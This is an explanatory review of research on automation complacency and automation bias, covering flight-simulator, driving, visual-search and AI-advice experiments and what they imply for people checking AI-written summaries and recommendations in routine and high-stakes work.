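# Checking AI output in routine and high-stakes work: when reliance becomes complacency

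## What is complacency, and how do routine and high-stakes tasks differ?

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than is warranted by how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure could do. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first examined the problem in settings such as aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where operators watch equipment that runs by itself nearly all the time. Artificial intelligence has since brought the same arrangement to office work, where a system produces a draft, summary or recommendation and a person is responsible for checking it. Researchers want to know how carefully people check, whether they check better when an error would have serious consequences, and when they can reasonably check less.

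Suppose a social worker records a client visit with an AI transcription tool and receives a summary for the case file a few minutes later. The last twenty summaries looked fine and the next visit starts in fifteen minutes, so the social worker files the new one without reading it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied such tools and consulted 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. According to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, but some spend a few minutes checking the output, others spend hours, and nobody is sure how much checking it needs. In *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) quotes one who checked the output and found that the tool had reported suicidal ideation in a client who never raised the subject.

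### The terms

Reliance is acting on an automated system's output, or on its silence, without doing the work oneself. Someone who files a summary unread is relying on output, while a plant operator who doesn't check the gauges because no alarm has sounded is relying on silence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as a social worker might if the council offered no other way of getting notes typed.

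Overreliance is accepting wrong output or giving a system work it cannot do well. Underreliance is rejecting correct output or withholding work the system would do better. Lee and See (2004) describe cases of both in *Trust in Automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

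Overreliance can come from complacency, which is looking too little, or from automation bias, which is looking but giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The social worker who never opens the summary may be complacent. A colleague who opens it, remembers that the client said nothing about suicide, and leaves the passage in because the tool must have picked something up shows automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the second term to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would include complacency. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing a remedy, since a person who has not looked and a person who has looked and deferred probably need different help. Researchers long studied the two separately, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed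 both sets of experiments to explain them with a single model.

By definition, someone who skips a check is complacent only if the system fails often enough, and a missed error does enough harm, to make the check worth doing. Leaving a summary unread might be sensible if the tool made one mistake in ten thousand summaries and that mistake was a misspelt street name. Calling someone complacent therefore requires some estimate of how often the system fails and how much harm a missed error does, and counting skipped checks is not enough to provide that estimate.

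The resulting errors are called omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the system. If the client had mentioned a violent partner but the summary left this out, a social worker who relied on the summary and arranged no protection would make an omission error. The social worker would make a commission error by sending a crisis team to the client because of the invented suicidal thoughts. Omission errors tend to be harder to trace afterwards because the person saw no reason to act and did nothing.

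### Why accuracy hides overreliance

Measuring how often the person and the system together reach the right answer is not enough, because reviewers who rely on the AI to very different degrees can score almost the same. For example, an AI gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 10 of them wrong. Reviewer A accepts them all and ends with 90 right answers. Reviewer B rejects 6 of the wrong answers but also 5 of the right ones, and every rejection reverses the answer. B keeps 85 of the AI's right answers, adds the 6 corrections, and ends with 91.

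| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right, of 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Right AI answers rejected, of 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0% | 11% |

A and B are nearly equal in accuracy, although A let every AI error through and B let through fewer than half. Whether the difference matters depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose the questions are about whether two medicines are safe to take together, each of the AI's wrong answers passes a dangerous pair, and each of B's mistaken rejections sends a harmless prescription back to the pharmacist for a second look. A has then passed ten dangerous prescriptions, while B has passed four and sent back five harmless ones. Accuracy counts each dangerous prescription passed and each harmless one sent back as one error.

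The example also makes B's task easier than most writing and analysis, because spotting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the same as correcting it. If B replaced only 3 of the 6 rejected wrong answers with right ones, B would finish with 88 correct answers, two fewer than the reviewer who checked nothing. An employer who looked only at final accuracy would conclude that checking does harm.

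The override rate, the share of outputs that a person rejects or changes, does not show whether someone is overrelying either. B's rate is 11%. A third reviewer who rejected 11 right answers and none of the wrong ones would have the same rate and finish with 79 right. Detecting overreliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong and counting separately what the person did with those. Experimenters can do this by planting errors, but an organisation usually cannot do it from its own records, because it would have corrected any outputs it knew were wrong.

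Even in experiments, researchers measure reliance inconsistently. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, though they had selected the studies for measuring appropriate reliance in some objective way. They also describe a finer measure, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that accounts for what the person thought before seeing the advice. If two people accept the same wrong answer, one may have already reached it independently, while the other had the right answer and gave it up. A simple count would include both as overreliance, although the AI changed only the second person's mind. The finer measure includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. It is based on how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct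 answer, and how often people who were right kept their own.

This requires asking people for their own answer first, which 20 of the 22 studies did. The design works well for studying automation bias, since it shows when advice displaced a better judgement, but poorly for studying complacency. Participants who must work through the problem before seeing the AI's answer cannot skip the work the way the social worker with the unread summary did. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. Most evidence about people who stop checking after a long run of good results has to come from other kinds of experiment.

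### Four properties of a task

A task can be both routine and high-stakes. Reading a dose off a label is easy, for example, but a mistake can kill. People who write about AI at work often treat routine and high-stakes tasks as opposites, and Raees and Papangelis mention "easy or low-stakes" tasks in a single phrase. The contrast combines at least four properties, and a task can rank high or low on each more or less independently.

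A routine task is one that a person does often and in much the same way, however serious an error would be. Repetition gives the person practice and many chances to see the system succeed. When the work consists of approving requests, the sheer number of them may wear down the person's attention, an effect known as approval fatigue.

The stakes of a task are the loss that follows if an error in a single case goes uncorrected, and they are separate from how routine the task is. Sorting a department's incoming mail and checking a hospital's prescriptions may be equally frequent and equally dull, but a missed error in a prescription can do more harm. A company negotiating its first merger faces high stakes in a task that is not routine. Small losses can also accumulate, so an error too small to matter in one invoice matters a good deal in a hundred thousand of them.

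As errors become rarer, each check is less useful and the case for checking less gets stronger. But people are also worst at catching rare errors. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the decline in people's detection of rare events the longer they spend watching for them.

Errors also differ in how hard they are to see. Some are obvious, like a spreadsheet formula that returns an error message. Others look just like correct output, and checking for them can take almost as much time and effort as doing the task from scratch. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes a similar problem in industry, where an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it. The operator sees no trend until the process is already beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. AI summaries often fail without obvious signs,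 because an invented sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

Hidden errors also distort what people learn from experience. If a tool makes a mistake in 10 out of 100 summaries and the reader notices only 2 of them, the tool will seem to be right 98% of the time. The reader could sensibly base the amount of checking on that apparent 2% failure rate and still check far too little for the actual rate of 10%. The problem would then be incomplete feedback more than a lack of diligence.

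Reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that clinics offer to women without symptoms, is both routine and high-stakes. Radiologists read one examination after another and nearly all are normal, but a missed cancer may go untreated until it has spread. Suppose, for illustration, that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that an AI system fails to mark one cancer in ten. The system would then miss a cancer in about 6 of every 10,000 examinations. A radiologist who reads 50 a day would meet such a case roughly once in 33 working days, with nothing to indicate which case it was, and might not learn of a missed cancer until much later, if ever. A rule such as "relax on routine work, check when it matters" therefore gives this radiologist no guidance. Published studies have measured how radiologists perform when an AI system errs.

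### Where the concern came from

Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, made the point about camouflage in a short paper on industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. She mainly argues that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, with skills that may have faded from lack of use.

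Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, and somebody has to notice if it stops working. Bainbridge argued that operators will not do this reliably, because they do not effectively monitor equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

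Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", and it would hold even for an operator who never tired. The plant uses a computer because it can decide faster than a person, consider more variables and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is not clear why human judgement should decide which of its outputs to accept.

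Bainbridge supports her argument with earlier studies and examples rather than a new experiment, and some parts of it fit present-day AI better than others. The half-hour limit applies to watching a nearly unchanging display, which is different from reading a summary. The real-time objection is also weaker when the social worker can replay the recording. Two of her points seem to carry over almost unchanged: attention fades after a long satisfactory run, and people struggle to judge work they could not have done themselves. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge's reasoning would predict this, because more reliable technology fails less often and so gives the person watching even less to see.

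In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the subject much of its vocabulary by distinguishing use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of normal checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About ten alarms in eleven are then false, and an operator who learns this may well start to ignore them all.

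Abuse, the last of the four, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this will affect human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes blame harder to assign. The social worker who files a summary unread may be misusing the tool. But if the council bought the tool to save time and then filled that time with more visits, leaving nobody time to read the summaries, the council's decision counts as abuse.

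## When do people stop noticing that automation has failed?

Bainbridge argued, citing other people's experiments, that operators do not keep checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people such equipment to watch and measured how many of its failures they caught. The three psychologists describe their results, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

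### A flight simulation with three tasks

Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand. Tracking in simulations of this kind usually means steering a drifting marker back to a target. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

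The researchers varied the automation's reliability, which was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation kept changing.

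The changing automation also took twenty minutes to go through one bad spell and one good one. By then its users had seen its performance shift and had a reason to keep checking, while users of the constant automation had seen no change. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so the comparison is between steady and changing systems, and we can learn less from it about good and bad ones. The comparison also raises the possibility of varying reliability on purpose to keep people alert.

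In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do except monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

| | Constant reliability | Reliability changes every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, tracking and fuel management together | Detection substantially worse after about 20 minutes | Detection better |
| Monitoring only | Very efficient | Very efficient |

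Detection suffered when people had other work to do and the automation gave no sign of changing. The second experiment shows that people could see the failures when they looked for them, and that steady automation alone did not make them stop looking. Being busy alone does not explain the poor detection either, because participants with changing automation had the same three tasks and caught more failures. Whether the poor detection was complacency depends on how much monitoring participants should have done.

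### One failure in a long run

The 1993 automation failed repeatedly within a session, which a real aircraft system would not do. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies with more realistic reliability. Participants again flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

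Participants were much worse at monitoring the system when its reliability was realistic. Their performance also declined as they gained experience with it, whereas practice improves performance on most tasks. More complex displays made monitoring more mentally demanding and detection much worse. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies and also reports that the harm from complexity grew with experience.

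As the automation became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. Reliability could have caused both, so this does not establish that trust caused the poor monitoring. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. This makes it more plausible that trust plays a role, but people who trust machines may also differ from others in other ways that affect their monitoring.

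Experiments with a single failure are realistic but yield little data, because each participant's session shows only whether that person caught the failure. If 14 of 20 people caught it in one group and 10 of 20 in another, the difference could easily be due to chance. These studies are therefore better at showing large effects than at estimating how many people would miss a given failure.

People may also keep using automation while it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Undergraduates' use of the automation was low, at 35% in normal conditions and 50% under high workload, which shows that people do not always hand work to a machine when they can. Their use did not drop after the automation failed, and in a follow-up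 with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

### Watching for a long time

People whose only task is to monitor do not always do it well. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a study in which Eric Greenlee of Texas Tech University and two colleagues put 60 licensed drivers in a simulator for 40 minutes. The simulated car steered itself and kept its speed on a straight road in fog. Other cars waited at intersections, and a few stuck out into the driver's lane. The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect the cars that stuck out, and asked them to press a button whenever they saw one.

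The task was hard because each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, and a dangerous one protruded by only 38 centimetres. Roughly one car in 19 was dangerous. To vary the demands of monitoring, the researchers showed some participants a car every two seconds and others a car every four. In each group, half the participants saw cars alternate between the left and right sides of the road, and the other half saw them appear on either side at random.

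Even in the first ten minutes, the best detection rate was close to 88%. Participants detected fewer hazards when cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. Between the first ten minutes and the last, detection fell by about 20% in the most demanding condition and by 6 or 7% in the least demanding. Chance could explain the difference between those two declines but not the overall decline, most of which had happened by the second ten-minute period.

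False alarms also declined, so participants might simply have become more reluctant to press the button. They had practised on a drive where dangerous cars were almost twice as common, and may have adjusted once they noticed there were now fewer. The researchers therefore measured willingness to respond separately from the ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones. Both had changed, so reluctance was only part of the explanation. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports that detection also fell steeply and reactions slowed during an earlier 40-minute drive.

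This is the vigilance decrement, which differs from complacency. Patricia DeLucia, one of Greenlee's co-authors, suggested that people may become complacent as they get used to a car that drives itself. But participants knew the automation could not detect these hazards, and they rated the monitoring as mentally demanding and stressful. A driver who tries hard for 40 minutes and still misses cars has not monitored less than the task required. Detection rates alone do not show whether a miss came from complacency or from the limits of sustained attention.

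Task difficulty is a likely reason why participants in the 1993 monitoring-only experiment did so much better, since complexity strongly affected detection in Bailey and Scerbo's studies. The driving task required a fine visual judgement every few seconds, with no chance of a second look.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Greenlee and his colleagues found that performance was worse when they made monitoring more demanding, so they favour overload, the idea that continuous monitoring uses up attention faster than it recovers. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise underload, in which a monotonous motorway drive gives people so little to do that their attention wanders. The cause affects the remedy, because an overloaded driver needs less to monitor and an underloaded one might benefit from more. The simulation cannot settle the question for ordinary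 driving, because drivers rarely have to judge a new hazard every two seconds.

Greenlee's study also had no group that drove manually, so it does not show how much of the decline was due to automation. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that compared manual driving with partial automation, found no significant overall change over time in how drivers responded to hazards. Response times did rise slightly under partial automation, while they stayed fairly stable in manual driving. This is the same direction as Greenlee's results, but the effect looks much weaker.

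### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been looking for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this by having observers search cluttered pictures for a target, such as a tool among overlapping photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

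Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. Some of the misses are hasty responses. In another experiment, observers caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

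Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity affects experts in their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in ordinary practice. Since the cancers were the same, the difference cannot be due to some being harder to see. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, though, because the reading session differed from a working day in other ways. For example, people who know they are in a study may take more care.

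People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, suggests that players gave less priority to items they hardly ever saw. A reviewer might similarly be good at finding a system's usual mistakes but poor at finding unusual ones, even if the system makes many mistakes overall.

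A more accurate system can therefore leave fewer uncaught errors in total while making each error more likely to be missed. As an illustration, suppose that people checking documents missed errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. If half of 10,000 documents contained an error, reviewers would miss 7% of 5,000 errors, or 350. If a better system reduced the share of documents with errors to 1%, they would miss 30% of 100 errors, or 30. Each error would be about four times as likely to get through, and anyone who expected reviewers to keep catching 93% of errors would predict 7 misses instead of 30.

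### How attention moves away

The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect both occur without automation. When people use automation, manual tasks also compete with the automated one for their attention, according to Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

A participant in the 1993 simulation can see the marker drift off target if she neglects the tracking task, but when she neglects the automated monitoring task, usually nothing happens, because there is no malfunction or the automation catches it. She therefore gives more of her attention to tracking and fuel. Each uneventful period seems to confirm that she can safely check the system display less often. She looks a little less each time, and can eventually miss a failure without ever having decided to stop monitoring.

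A run without noticeable errors can be weak evidence that a tool is reliable. The social worker described earlier had seen twenty summaries in a row that looked fine. A tool that got one summary in twenty wrong, with errors falling at random, would produce a run of twenty correct ones more than a third of the time. So even if the social worker had read all twenty closely and found no errors, the tool could still have an error rate that most councils would find alarming.

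The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the problem is attention, because expertise helps someone recognise a malfunction on the display but does not make them look at the display. More practice with a reliable system also means more uneventful periods. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring worsened with experience fits this account.

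Aviation incident reports give the attentional account some further support. Gawron describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which people had lost track of the situation. The most common problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less common category. But the two categories may overlap. On the attentional account, a pilot becomes absorbed in another task partly because the automation has given no trouble, so the same lapse could count as either.

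Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In an experiment described in Gawron's review, 40 undergraduates completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, designed to measure this tendency, and then did much the same three tasks as in the 1993 study. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring the automated system and at tracking, which they did by hand. Questionnaire scores also correlated strongly with a tendency to boredom and to everyday lapses of attention. The questionnaire may therefore have measured general inattentiveness, so an employer could not safely use it to identify people who rely too much on machines.

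### The effect of more automation

If people pay less attention to whatever a machine handles, giving the machine more to do should make its failures harder to deal with. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to see how people's performance varied with the degree of automation. It used a framework that divides work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when the machine takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. By this standard, a tool that recommends what to do about a client is more automated than one that transcribes the client's visit.

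More automation tended to improve performance when everything worked, and it reduced people's workload. But it also tended to make people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. An organisation that tests a tool only under normal conditions will therefore see the benefits but few of the drawbacks.

Researchers disagree about how far this pattern extends beyond the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. In their view, simple and complex systems differ in kind, and the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. If they are right, an average over 18 experiments is a reason to test for poor recovery in a particular control room or hospital, but not a way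 to predict how poor the recovery will be.

### Applying the findings to AI-written text

Participants in these experiments did not read documents. The driving studies differ most from reading, because a car that a participant missed was gone in a third of a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, in which people watch for brief signals, and medical screening, in which the image stays until the reader moves on. An AI summary also stays on the screen, and its reader can take a break, reread a passage or return later. The decline in detection after 20 minutes in a simulator is therefore no reason by itself to expect the same decline in checking. Someone who approves a continuous stream of AI outputs under time pressure is in a position closer to the driver's.

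Visual search is a better comparison because the searcher, like someone checking AI output, decides when to stop looking. But searchers generally know what they are looking for, and a tool or a weapon looks different from its surroundings. A wrong date in a summary looks like any other date, and an omission leaves nothing to see. Employers therefore cannot use miss rates from search experiments to estimate what share of errors their staff will miss in AI-written text. Still, errors will probably be harder for readers to catch as they become rarer, because this effect has appeared in many kinds of search.

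The 1993 finding about competing tasks probably applies most widely. People who check AI output nearly always have other work, and neglecting that work usually brings complaints sooner than neglecting the checking. A client notices if a social worker is late for a visit, while an unread summary may cause no trouble for months. The experiment also suggests that a person who catches errors well when tested with nothing else to do may catch far fewer during ordinary work.

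But participants in all these experiments had agreed to monitor the automation, and the researchers measured how well they did it. Outside the laboratory, people can also decide not to check. A social worker who files a summary without opening it has made that decision, which is different from missing a failure because a tracking task has absorbed your attention. Failure detection rates from a simulator don't measure how often people decide not to check, or how often that decision is right.

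## When do people act on a wrong recommendation?

Participants in the monitoring experiments had to notice when a machine had missed something. Many systems also recommend what to do, and a recommendation can be wrong even when better evidence is on the same screen. Following such a recommendation is called a commission error. Two experiments from the late 1990s measured how often people make this error, one with professional pilots and one with students. Several researchers worked on both, and later accounts sometimes mix up the results.

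### Pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported how pilots of highly automated aircraft responded when automation failed in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. The alerting system then gave a false warning of an engine fire.

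Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule but had not followed it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so some pilots may think they had followed the rule.

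The pilots also missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. That rate is probably a better guide to their general performance than their near-unanimous response to the fire message, because the fire message was a single kind of alarm in an emergency where hesitating could be dangerous.

Neither figure shows what the pilots would have done without automation. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the problem shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who had paper checklists.

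### Students with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the second experiment in 1999. They gave 80 students a much simpler flight simulation, and half of the students had an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone.

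The eight trials included 100 map and gauge events. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of them, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. A wrong instruction might be to respond to a gauge that was not in the red zone. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

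| | Pilots, 1998 | Students with an aid, 1999 | Students without an aid, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors | 55% | 41% | 3% |
| Commission errors | Virtually all pilots, for the false fire message | 65% | Not possible |

Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), for example, mix the two studies in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*. They credit Skitka and colleagues with an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate approaching 100%, but those are the pilots' figures. They also say that people with the aid performed worse than people without it, a comparison that comes from the students and is true only of the events where the aid failed.

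Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. They got roughly 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and roughly 6 fewer right on the other 12. If the 88 were routine position reports and the 12 were engine failures, the aid would do more harm than good.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%. A likely reason is that they were busy with the joystick and did not compare each instruction with the gauges.

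In a follow-up with 144 students, some worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. The students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### Three routes to the same error

A social worker might send a crisis team because an AI summary invented suicidal thoughts. She may not have opened the transcript, may have skimmed it and missed that suicide never came up, or may have noticed the conflict and trusted the summary over the transcript.

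Skimming information without taking it in falls somewhere between complacency and automation bias, because the person has, in a sense, checked. The pilots' false memories show why researchers can't rely on asking people afterwards which of these happened.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch had participants supervise a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Participants had to click to see readings such as tank levels, so the researchers could record which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

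Some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Others had opened them and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The researchers concluded that people can make a commission error because they don't open all the readings, don't pay attention to them, or discount them. But click records show only which readings were on the screen, so telling inattention from discounting takes some inference.

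Skitka tested for discounting in a different way, by giving 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine plane and heard a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which differed in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

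Both sources were in front of the students, so failing to look at the other source could no longer explain a preference for the computer. On average the students showed no preference, although they should have chosen the computer's engine more often if people discount other evidence in favour of automation. They generally followed the more reliable source, and were about equally likely to choose either when the two were equally reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also showed no overall preference for the computer.

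Skitka took this as evidence that the students in the simulator had failed to look. That seems a reasonable reading of the averages, but in the aeroplane scenario some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. The scenarios also stated exactly how reliable each source was, which people at work rarely know. A social worker who doesn't know how reliable the transcription tool or her own memory is could still defer to the tool.

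The car and reactor scenarios suggested that people also follow bad advice because they tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the car scenario, one source indicated engine trouble and the other indicated that all was well. When stopping was safe, students tended to believe whichever source gave them a reason to stop, even if it was the less reliable one. The simulator's wrong instructions had always called for action, while the gauges generally implied that students should do nothing or do something else. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a preference for acting, and the rate might be lower for an aid that wrongly advises people to do nothing.

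### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

In the simulator, people had to press a button to obey a wrong instruction but could ignore it by doing nothing. In office work, rejecting an AI's answer usually takes more work than accepting it, since accepting takes one click and rejecting means finding a better answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work makes people accept more errors.

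Researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed them tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value attributed to an AI, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these values themselves to control which were wrong and what kind of error each contained. They randomly assigned participants either to only mark wrong values as incorrect or to enter the correct value as well.

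Participants who had to enter a value accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had expected, but they also accepted more of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The added work therefore changed the kind of errors people made more than the number. Reluctance to do the work could explain both changes, since it would discourage people from rejecting any recommendation. Mistaken rejections may also have dropped because people who had to look for the right value sometimes found that the AI had already given it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

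Requiring people to correct the values they reject could make the results worse, even if accuracy is no lower, when accepting a wrong value does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person decide which values to reject and another replace them.

A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

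The study did not assign these attitudes, so the result does not show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate. People who are sceptical of AI may also be more careful readers in general. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered the questions about attitudes. The others performed much like those with favourable attitudes, so online workers recruited in the usual way may accept AI errors more often than the sceptics did.

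### Does better AI make people try less?

If people work less hard when they expect the AI to be right, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier working paper by Dell'Acqua, models this argument mathematically and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a worker decides whether to hire a candidate after seeing an AI's assessment. A correct decision is worth 1. Checking the candidate carefully always reveals the right answer but reduces the worker's payoff by some amount between 0 and 0.5. The worker therefore checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate is greater than that amount. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.2, for example, the worker checks when there is more than a 20% chance that the AI is wrong and otherwise follows the AI.

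A more accurate AI less often leaves the worker with enough doubt to check, so the worker checks fewer candidates and lets the AI's remaining errors through. With a completely useless AI, the worker would check everyone and make perfect decisions. This odd result assumes that checking never fails. Dell'Acqua assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the conflict between AI quality and worker effort would remain if checking improved accuracy without making it perfect.

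The 181 recruiters hired for the experiment each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview. The applications were built from an international survey that had tested people's skills, and recruiters were told to judge only mathematical ability, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received either no AI recommendations or recommendations that were 100%, about 85% or about 75% accurate. Those who received recommendations knew the accuracy level, and all recruiters could earn a bonus for accurate decisions.

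The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. In the remaining 32, compared with recruiters who had the 85% AI, those with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI's recommendations less often. They also clicked to open more of each application, although the evidence for this was weaker.

Recruiters with the 75% AI also scored higher for accuracy than those with the stronger AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The weaker AI may therefore have helped recruiters match their confidence to the evidence more than it helped them choose the right candidates. The two groups together included only 81 recruiters after Dell'Acqua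 excluded people who failed an attention check.

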